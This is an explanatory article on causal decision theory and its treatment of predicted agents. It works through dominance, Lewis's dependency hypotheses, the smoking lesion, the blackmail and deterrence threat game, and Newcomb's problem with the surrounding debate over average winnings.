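# Causal decision theory when others predict the agent: blackmail and deterrence

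## Background: how causal decision theory ranks acts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when it is uncertain how each would turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) is one of its two most influential schools. Under CDT, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s. Soares and Fallenstein criticised it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), but called it the modern academic standard.

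Much of the controversy over CDT concerns agents whom other people can predict. A blackmailer writes to victims who seem likely to pay, and an aggressor attacks a neighbour who seems unlikely to retaliate. Both predict what the agent will choose and act on that prediction before the agent chooses. An agent who follows CDT can then end up with less than one who does not, and philosophers disagree about whether such an agent has reasoned badly or was merely unlucky in what others expected. The difficulty comes from how CDT ranks acts, which is easiest to see in cases without prediction.

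### Acts, states and outcomes

A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are her *acts*. Passing and failing are, for the moment, the *states* of the world. Each pairing of an act with a state yields an *outcome*, and a number, the outcome's *utility*, measures how much she wants it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives her these utilities:

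| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, since 5 is greater than 1 and −2 is greater than −8. One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Not studying therefore dominates studying, so the student decides not to study.

She has made a mistake, because studying raises her chance of passing. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that she will pass if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not. An act's *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, which here means the agent's own degree of confidence. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

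Decision theorists agree on that verdict but disagree about why the reasoning fails. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" has two senses. A state is evidentially independent of an act if learning that the agent had done the act would not change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. The states in the student's table are not independent of her acts in either sense, so we cannot use her case to determine which kind of independence matters. Theorists who require causal independence arrive at CDT, while those who require evidential independence arrive at its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT).

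### The formula and its variants

In a 1981 paper, David Lewis repaired tables like the student's by changing what counts as a state. In his version, each state is a *dependency hypothesis*, which is a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. The student needs only three such hypotheses if she rules out that studying could make her fail. Her earlier percentages then determine her confidence in each.

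| Dependency hypothesis K | P(K) | Value if she studies | Value if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She would pass only if she studied | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She would fail either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

The middle row breaks the dominance argument, because there studying does better. Adding up the columns gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, the same figures as before. Lewis's general formula for the expected utility of an act A is

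U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses, P(K) is the agent's confidence that K is the true one, and V(A & K) is the value of doing A if K is true. An agent who follows CDT chooses the act with the highest U.

The formula weights each K by P(K), which stays the same whichever act the agent is evaluating. An act may be evidence about which K is true, but that evidence does not enter the sum. Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Lewis allowed for such evidence, since his dependency hypotheses are causally independent of the act but need not be probabilistically independent of it. So if one act does better than another under every K to which the agent gives any credence, it has the higher expected utility however the agent divides that credence. With states of this kind, dominance is again a safe guide, at least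 according to causal decision theorists.

Lewis did not start the theory. Robert Stalnaker proposed the central idea in a letter to him dated 21 May 1972, which appeared in print as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. Stalnaker suggested weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional: how likely is it that this would happen if I were to do A? Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in 1978, and it was they who drew the contrast between causal and evidential decision theory. Their formula is

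U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, O would result) · V(O),

with the sum running over outcomes O. In the student's case it gives Lewis's answer, and it is easy to see why. "If she were to study, she would pass" is true on the first two dependency hypotheses and false on the third, so its probability is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. A dependency hypothesis of this simple sort is just a bundle of such conditionals, one for each act.

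The two formulas can give different values when there is no fact about what would have happened. Gallow gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps it is neither true that the coin would land heads if someone took the bet nor true that it would land tails. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the Gibbard and Harper formula assigns the bet a value of zero, the same as declining it, even though the bet loses at least $99. Lewis's hypotheses avoid this problem by specifying the chance of each result under each act. In 1980, Brian Skyrms had described the hypotheses as full specifications of the factors outside the agent's influence. Later versions by Howard Sobel and James Joyce cover cases in which even the chances are indefinite. These differences hardly matter for blackmail and deterrence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal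 Decision Theory* reports that the versions make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, and Lewis thought that causal decision theorists shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation.

Computer scientists and statisticians tend to use a version of CDT built on Judea Pearl's work. A causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, that determine the variable's value from its direct causes. To evaluate an act, one replaces the act's equation with a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. Everything upstream keeps its original probability. Pearl writes this operation as "do", so under CDT the agent should choose the a that maximises E[U | do(A = a)], the expected utility given that intervention. Like Lewis's connective for counterfactual conditionals, Pearl's operator leaves the act's own causes unchanged, and Sjölander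 (2026) remarks in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that the two are similar in spirit.

Suppose you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the other and smash the glass, so your throw will have caused the breakage, even though the window was going to break anyway. Gallow, who takes the case from Brian Hedden, argues that CDT is about causal influence, meaning whether the thing you care about varies with what you choose, rather than causation in this sense. You have no influence over whether the window breaks, so CDT gives you no reason to make the effort of throwing.

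### The smoking lesion

EDT takes its classic form from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). It weights each state by its probability conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A & S).

In the notation of causal models, EDT ranks acts by E[U | A = a], which uses ordinary conditioning where CDT uses "do". An agent who follows EDT looks for the act that it would be the best news to learn they had done. According to Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, CDT has you aim to improve the world you are in, while EDT has you aim to give yourself good news about it. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the two theories agree about what is valuable but disagree about the epistemic perspective from which to evaluate an act, that is, about which suppositions an agent should make in imagining it done. Joyce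 supports this with a theorem that derives both theories from one set of constraints on preference and belief.

The two perspectives give the same ranking in the student's case, because studying is correlated with passing only by helping to cause it. The theories rank acts differently when an act is correlated with something it does not influence. In the standard example, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and, separately, cancer, while smoking itself does not cause cancer. Real cigarettes do cause cancer, but when the link became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted a hidden common cause as the explanation, according to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

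Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, supply figures. The agent gains the equivalent of $1,000 by smoking and $1,000,000 by not dying of cancer. People with the lesion develop cancer 99 per cent of the time, people without it 1 per cent of the time, and the agent can neither observe nor control whether she has it. There are two dependency hypotheses to consider:

| | Has the lesion | Has no lesion |
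|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 11,000 | 991,000 |
| Refrains | 10,000 | 990,000 |

Smoking is better by 1,000 in each column, so an agent who follows CDT smokes, whatever probability she gives to having the lesion. If that probability is one half, smoking is worth 501,000 to her and refraining is worth 500,000.

EDT evaluates each act using the probability of the lesion given that act. Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of abstainers have the lesion, and that the agent treats her own choice as evidence just as she would anyone else's. The expected utility of smoking is then 0.8 × 11,000 + 0.2 × 991,000 = 207,000, and that of refraining is 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 990,000 = 794,000, so an agent who follows EDT refrains. She would also refrain if the correlation were much weaker. Each percentage point by which smoking raises the probability of the lesion lowers the expected utility of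 smoking by 9,800, so a difference of just over a tenth of a percentage point outweighs the 1,000 gained by smoking.

This abstinence does not lower the agent's risk of cancer. She gives up something she enjoys and only avoids a piece of bad evidence. Stalnaker wrote in his letter that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing the act. Lewis complained, in the paper reprinted as Lewis (1988), *Causal decision theory*, that the non-causal theory commends an irrational policy of "managing the news". CDT was meant to stop agents from making sacrifices to get good evidence about things they could not change.

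Stalnaker also saw that real agents may not know which kind of correlation they face. His letter describes a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both. CDT needs no new principle to handle this case. Cancer depends on smoking in only some of the man's dependency hypotheses, and the correlation gives him a reason to abstain only to the extent that he believes those hypotheses.

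Defenders of EDT usually answer the lesion case with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire (the "tickle"). The desire is already evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds none. The probability of cancer is then the same whether she smokes or refrains, so EDT permits smoking. This is a good reply in many realistic cases, but it assumes that agents know their own desires and how those desires lead to choices. Critics from Lewis onward have objected that a theory of rational choice should also serve agents who lack that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a limit that bears directly on blackmail: EDT and CDT may still disagree if a predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

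Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, whose view Schwarz discusses, doubt that the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is about rationality. They suggest that everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and that the two sides differ over whether to regard the agent's act as an intervention from outside the causal system. If it is an intervention, it provides no evidence about its usual causes, so conditioning on it gives the same answer as causal decision theory.

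The lesion case is best read as a motivation for CDT, not as proof that CDT is right everywhere. Sjölander judges a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could impose it on a whole population. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if the agents' models of their situation are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. The lesion case meets the second condition because an agent's decision theory doesn't affect whether they have the lesion. The condition fails if another person can read signs of how the agent decides, such as eye movements or body language, and hands out benefits accordingly. The agent's decision theory then affects the payoff by a second route, and the proof no longer applies.

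### Predictors, commitments and policies

A *predictor* is any party that forms an expectation of the agent's choice and acts on it before the agent makes that choice. The best-known example is the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who puts a million dollars in a box if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum behind, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The definition also covers lenders, kidnappers and the generals of neighbouring states. A predictor need not be infallible, and its *error rate* is the probability that it expects a choice the agent would not make.

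Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem is a small example with most of the features of the larger ones. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

Game theorists would use *backward induction*, which solves a game from its last move by assuming that each player will do what is best for them when their turn comes. The agent moves last, once safe in the city. Paying would cost $1,000 and could not cause a rescue that has already happened, so an agent who cares only about money keeps it. At the previous move, the driver works this out and leaves the agent in the desert. Any player who reasons this way about someone else's later move is a predictor in the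 sense just given. Understanding the agent's incentives is enough for the driver to make the prediction.

A *commitment* is a step taken in advance that removes a later option or makes it worse for the agent. If the hitchhiker could hand over a watch worth $5,000 as security, keeping the $1,000 would cost more than paying it, and the driver would have a reason to stop. CDT allows commitments. It ranks handing over the watch by its effects, as it does any other act, and those effects include the driver's decision.

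Commitments also show how predictors differ from lesions. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend a rival to CDT, imagine offering a CDT agent two binding promises. The first, never to smoke, takes effect before any cancer has spread. She declines it because it would not improve her chance of survival. The second, to leave the smaller sum behind in Newcomb's problem, takes effect before the predictor has made a prediction. She accepts it at once because it makes the million much more likely. The two problems look alike at the moment of choice, when the lesion and the prediction are both in the past, but an earlier commitment can influence only the prediction.

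A *policy* is a plan that says what to do in each situation that might arise, including those that never do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, treat it as a set of decision rules, one for each decision the agent faces, that determine what the agent does given what it has observed. For example, "pay the driver if I reach the city" is part of a policy, while paying the driver is an act. The distinction matters when a driver leaves a hitchhiker in the desert because he predicts that the hitchhiker wouldn't pay. The driver is responding to the hitchhiker's policy, even though the hitchhiker never reaches the city and so never gets to choose whether to pay.

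### The threat game

Blackmail and deterrence have the same structure, with two players and at most two moves. The first mover decides whether to act against the second mover. If the first mover holds back, the game ends. If the first mover acts, the second mover must either give way or bear a cost. Each pair in the tree below lists the first mover's payoff, then the second mover's. All letters stand for positive amounts, and c is larger than p.

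```
First mover
 |
 |-- holds back ------------------------->  (0, 0)
 |
 '-- acts
      |
      Second mover
       |
       |-- gives way -------------------->  (g, -p)
       |
       '-- bears the cost --------------->  (-h, -c)
```

If the first mover acts, it gains g if the second mover gives way and loses h if the second mover resists. The second mover prefers that the first mover hold back, since it loses p by giving way and a larger amount, c, by resisting. Blackmail and deterrence both fit this game tree, as follows.

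| | Blackmail | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| First mover | The blackmailer | A would-be attacker |
| To act | Demand payment under threat of harm | Attack |
| To give way | Pay | Let the attack stand |
| To bear the cost | Refuse, and suffer the harm | Retaliate, at one's own expense |
| The agent's part in the threat | Its target | Its maker |

*Blackmail* here means a threat to do something harmful to both sides unless the target pays, made because the blackmailer expects payment. *Deterrence* means preventing an act by making whoever would do it expect retaliation. In each column, the agent whose decision theory is in question moves second. The blackmailer's first move is a threat, and the target must decide whether to defy it. The defender has issued a threat before the game begins and, after an attack, must decide whether to carry it out. Defying the blackmailer and retaliating against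 the attacker both mean accepting c when p was available.

The tree simplifies blackmail by assuming that harm always follows refusal. If the blackmailer could still back out, the tree would need a third move. At that move, the blackmailer would be in the same position as the defender, whose threat has been ignored and who must decide whether carrying it out is worthwhile.

The second mover's choice matters both when the first mover predicts it and when the second mover's turn comes. A second mover who applies Lewis's formula on their turn is choosing after the demand or attack. The first mover's act is then the same under every dependency hypothesis the second mover takes seriously, so the second mover compares only the consequences of the possible responses.

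## The dominance argument for taking both boxes

Causal decision theorists have defended this reasoning at greatest length in Newcomb's problem, where another party has already acted on a prediction of the agent's choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. When Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, so many readers wrote in that Nozick agreed to go through their letters. Gardner printed Nozick's response the following year in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

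The agent faces two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes (*two-boxing*) or only the opaque one (*one-boxing*). A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves it empty if it expects her to decide by some random event, so she can't avoid the problem by tossing a coin. She knows all of this, and nobody can now change what is in the boxes.

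| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The argument step by step

The case for two-boxing runs as follows.

1. The predictor has already acted, so the opaque box now contains either $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. If it contains the million, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one.
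3. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking one.
4. Nothing she does now has any influence on whether it is full or empty.
5. So she will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor did, and she should take both.

Steps 2 and 3 just restate the columns of the table. Step 1 is hard to deny, but Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until someone opens it, just as an electron in the two-slit experiment does not definitely go through one slit or the other. Nozick answered by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. The contents are then clearly settled, yet the agent seems to face the same decision as before.

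The remaining premise, step 4, is the one the argument depends on most. Suppose that instead of anyone predicting the agent's choice, she writes it on a card, and an assistant reads the card before filling the opaque box. The amounts in the table are unchanged, and two-boxing is still better by $1,000 in each column. But anyone who writes "both" now gets $1,000, and anyone who writes "one" gets a million. Dominance reasoning misleads the agent here, as it misled the student who decided not to study, because her act helps determine which column she is in.

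Lewis's dependency hypotheses distinguish the two cases. In Newcomb's problem the agent has two hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. If she gives the first a probability of q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is better for every q. In the open version, where an assistant reads her card, the true hypothesis is instead that the box will be full if she writes "one" and empty if she writes "both", so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes one box in the open version and both in Newcomb's problem.

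Some of Gardner's readers thought this difference was an illusion. Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, called Newcomb's problem "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". Nozick replied that anyone who says this must explain why nearly everyone finds the open version easy and Newcomb's version hard, since whatever makes Newcomb's version harder might also be a reason to decide it differently.

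A more common objection was that dominance reasoning needs evidential independence, which fails here because one-boxing is a sign that the box is full. One can also redraw the table with columns in which the predictor is right or wrong, which do satisfy that condition if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone:

| | Predictor was right | Predictor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
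| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table, so an agent who uses it must compare expected utilities instead. Nozick had formulated this position himself in 1969 but rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease that will also kill any child of his. The gene for the disease also produces a tendency towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be a sign that S is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since playing baseball cannot change who the man's father was.

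The case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, and it supports the causal condition over the evidential one. It does not by itself show that Newcomb's problem should be decided the same way. Nozick required anyone who argues from a clear case to an unclear one, himself included, to explain why the unclear one is less clear, without appealing to anything that might be a reason for deciding it differently. In the gene case, nobody examines how the person reasons about careers, but the predictor may well examine how the agent reasons about boxes. Critics of CDT have concentrated on that difference.

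### What each kind of chooser wins

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The predictor's error rate is then 1 − p. One-boxers get the million whenever the predictor is right and nothing otherwise, so their average winnings are

1,000,000p.

Two-boxers get $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when it is wrong, which gives an average of

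1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

The two averages are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, so p = 0.5005. Above that, one-boxers do better on average, and the gap widens quickly as p rises.

| Accuracy p | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
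| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares set the accuracy at 99 per cent and get the same $990,000 and $11,000, although their paper gives the larger figure as $999,000 in one place.

The break-even point is close to one half because the sums are so unequal. For a small sum k and a large sum m, it is 1/2 + k/(2m). If the first box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 55 per cent of the time for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. The formula also assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. Many of Gardner's correspondents assumed this without saying so when they gave 0.5005 as their cut-off, and the political scientist William Riker suggested that people who chose differently merely valued money differently. Nozick doubted this explanation, since two people can agree about every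 ordinary gamble and still disagree about the boxes. The dominance argument requires only that the agent prefer more money to less.

An agent who follows EDT weights the outcomes by p, so the averages above are her expected utilities. She takes one box whenever p is above 0.5005. An agent who follows CDT weights the outcomes by q, her confidence that the box is already full. If she knows how she decides and knows that the predictor is good, q will be close to zero. She takes both boxes, expecting to leave with $1,000, because she believes she would get nothing by taking only one. When several readers accused two-boxers of trying to outwit the predictor, Nozick pointed out that two-boxers expected the predictor to have foreseen their choice.

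People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 both. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that the predictor could not exist, and five recommended some form of cheating. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two boxes. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that 39.0 per cent of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured two boxes and 31.2 per cent one, while roughly 30 per cent endorsed neither.

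### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so clever, they have thousands when one-boxers have millions. Lewis used the taunt as the title of his paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out a version of the argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that everyone can see that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, so CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse. They conclude that if everyone knows this, it is rational to take one box.

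Lewis did not dispute that one-boxers end up richer on average. He answered that two-boxers are poor because "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". The million was already missing when they chose. Gibbard and Harper had made the same point in 1978, arguing that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards the people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to call such people "pre-rewarded", to make clear that their irrational act does not cause them to get the money. Joyce defended two-boxing in the same way in 1999, arguing that most two-boxers never had the opportunity to win a million.

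Causal decision theorists give the same reply even when the predictor cannot make mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it oversimplifies the problem to say that the agent is then just choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. A one-boxer is certain to get a million, but she would have got $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes, and Howard Sobel argued that certainty about the prediction does not change the character of the problem. The causal theorist has to say something a little odd, that the agent would have received an amount that nobody in her position ever receives. But this follows directly from step 4, because if her choice has no influence on the contents of the box, a full box would have stayed full if she had taken both.

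Lewis hoped both sides would accept that a sufficiently good predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor that instead leaves a million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT counts it as rational after all. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two equally, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and the two are not equal. Such a predictor is therefore impossible. Followers of EDT can never be sure, when they choose, that the predictor has rewarded the choice they think irrational, so they are free to reject the moral that Gibbard and Harper drew. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff.

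The argument from average winnings assumes the point in dispute, a weakness that Lewis's standoff does not bring out. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), notes that an option's expected return, as one-boxers calculate it, is exactly what EDT tells an agent to maximise. The premise that rational agents maximise it is therefore EDT itself. Schwarz makes the same complaint about defining "foreseeably better" in terms of probabilities conditional on the act. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, made a similar objection in 1973, that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people when they should compare the payoffs open to one individual.

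Wells thinks the taunt is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers get rich and two-boxers do not because one-boxers choose well. He answers with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque one contains $1,000,000 if an observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is far richer because of eye color, despite giving up $1,000 every time. Wells argues that some property of the brain has the same role in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers tend to have this property, two-boxers tend to lack it, and the predictor fills the box for those who have it.

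In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow offers causal theorists a different test of success, on which the mark of rationality is creating wealth over the long run rather than having it. One-boxers don't create the million, because it was already in the box before they chose.

### Whether the predictor is fair

Followers of FDT reject the comparison with eye colour. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are unfair. For example, a predictor might enrich only agents who follow the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Their wealth would be no argument for the rule, because the predictor would be rewarding a decision procedure, and agents can't choose which procedure they run. But Newcomb's predictor, they argue, fills the box for anyone who will take one box, whatever their reason, and agents can choose whether to take one box. So the problem penalizes two-boxers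 rather than rational agents, and it begs the question to assume that these are the same people.

The distinction is real, and it answers the suggestion that CDT does badly only because someone designed a problem to make it do badly. It is less effective against Wells. Unlike having blue eyes, taking one box is something an agent can choose, but the predictor has left by the time she chooses. For Wells, a comparison between agents is fair only if they are equally likely to face each dependency hypothesis, and in Newcomb's problem they are not. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the payoffs depend only on what agents do or would do, and Newcomb's problem meets that standard. If a blackmailer singles out a victim because she would pay, Wells's standard implies that she has worse luck than other people, while Yudkowsky and Soares's implies that she has a worse way of choosing.

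Yudkowsky and Soares also reject dominance as neutral ground. Someone who says that two-boxing beats one-boxing in each column is imagining that the act changes while the prediction stays fixed. They compare this to watching a sound calculator add 6,288 and 1,048, then imagining that it displays 3,159 although the sum is still 7,336. If the prediction comes from an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, they say, we should imagine the act and the prediction changing together, and then switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. They conclude that every theory has its own notion of dominance and that none can use it to refute another.

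They overstate this slightly. Their evidential version of "dominance" only compares expected utilities, with no states to compare the acts in, so it isn't dominance in the ordinary sense. But their main point still holds. Step 5 won't persuade someone who doubts that causal independence is what matters, because inferring "should take both" from "better in each column" already relies on that claim. Huw Price and Yang Liu go further in a collection that Ahmed edited, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. They find it mysterious why, on an objectivist view of causation, causal dominance should have any special connection with rational choice.

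The reviewer suggests that causal theorists could answer by appealing to actual value. The agent does not know how much either option is worth, but if the contents are fixed, she does know that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A rational person who knows which of two options is actually better should presumably take it. One-boxers can still ask why the comparison matters. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that an agent who expects to two-box could justify doing so only by the aim of getting more than she would if she one-boxed, and that this aim is not good enough. But wanting to do better than one otherwise would is surely a perfectly ordinary aim, and it is the only one the man choosing between scholarship and baseball needs.

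Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim that two-boxers lacked an opportunity. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's examples from the philosophy of free will, in which a controller is ready to intervene but never has to. In one, a chip in Jones's brain would make him vote for Obama at the first sign of an inclination to vote for McCain. Jones votes for Obama unprompted, but many philosophers say he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

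Ahmed turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones must press one of two buttons, M or O, and pressing O pays $1,000. A certain pattern always occurs in his brain shortly before he decides to press M, but it can also occur when he doesn't go on to make that decision. If the chip detects the pattern, the controller rewires the machine so that either button pays an additional million. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M. The controller had made sure that he had no opportunity to press M without receiving the million, just as the other controller had made sure that he could not vote for McCain. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

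Ahmed claims only that anyone who accepts the usual description of Frankfurt's examples cannot use the opportunity defence in this case. A causal theorist can reject that description, and might say that a controller who never acts takes away no opportunity. She might instead say that Jones could not have pressed M at all because he lacked the pattern, but then he seems to have had no choice for a theory of rational choice to evaluate.

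Wells tries to break the standoff from the other side, with a problem in which luck treats everyone alike and followers of EDT still end up poorer. A box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent may take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, which would be a pure waste of money. After the toss, a reliable predictor forecasts whether she will pay and sets a light:

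| | Expected to take the box free | Expected to pay for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | A second coin decides |
| Invoice in the box | A second coin decides | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose she follows EDT, trusts the predictor completely, and sees that the light is on. Paying for the box would be evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, and given that prediction the light comes on only if the cheque is inside, so she would expect a certain gain of $3,000. If she took the box free, there would be a one-in-three chance that it held the invoice, and she would expect to gain about $2,667 on average. So she pays. If the light is off, taking the box free would be evidence of a certain loss of $4,000, while paying would mean an average loss of about $3,667, so she pays then too.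 She foresees that she would waste $3,000 whatever the light shows, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box free. On average, she loses $1,000 a round. An agent who follows CDT looks at the light, takes the box free in either case, and gains an average of $1,000 a round, even though the coin gives both agents cheques equally often.

Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), argues that four different decision problems fit Wells's description, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. As Weatherson summarises the objection, the two agents start in different positions because each knows which theory she will follow later, and this evidence bears on whether to look. Weatherson finds the objection awkward for Ahmed because the two agents in Newcomb's problem also have different evidence, since one expects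 a full box and the other an empty one. If that difference makes it unfair to compare their winnings, the original taunt fails too.

An exchange over an earlier example went much the same way. Frank Arntzenius described a series of baseball bets in which, he argued, EDT does predictably worse. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, objected that the example was subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong population of acts. The second objection is close to what two-boxers say about Newcomb's problem.

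Weatherson's own example is meant to avoid Ahmed's complaint. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted her whole strategy, but has not seen the coin, hears what she says and guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants only to guess correctly. The agent's payoffs are these:

| Coin | Agent says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
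| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because saying it is a sign that the demon expected it and will guess tails, which would give her 44. Saying "Up" is a sign that the demon expected "Up" both times and will have to guess at random, which would give her 34 on average. But her strategy reveals the coin to the demon every time, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT, which goes beyond Lewis's in cases where neither act dominates, says "Up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing, so this follower gets the 400 one time in four and averages 127.

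Weatherson does not take this as a victory for Gallow. Lowering the 400 to anything below 60 would give EDT the higher average winnings, yet that payoff does not affect what either theory recommends after tails, the only case where they disagree. Average winnings measure which theory it would have been best to adopt before the coin landed. Neither EDT nor CDT tells an agent to choose on that basis once she has seen how it landed, so in Weatherson's view a follower of EDT cannot consistently cite average winnings against CDT. He leaves open whether the argument is available to theorists who do rank choices by the best plan to have adopted, such as followers of FDT, who are the critics best placed to use it.

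### Predictors who could exist

Much of the resistance to two-boxing comes from imagining a predictor who is almost never wrong, and Ahmed has called even a version with 90 per cent accuracy science fiction. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) thinks that philosophers have failed to agree for fifty-seven years because they have not described the problem concretely. EDT and CDT conflict as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, and accuracy well short of perfection requires nothing supernatural. A predictor with present-day technology could exploit statistical patterns by examining participants and consulting their histories, such as their ages or their grades in certain courses.

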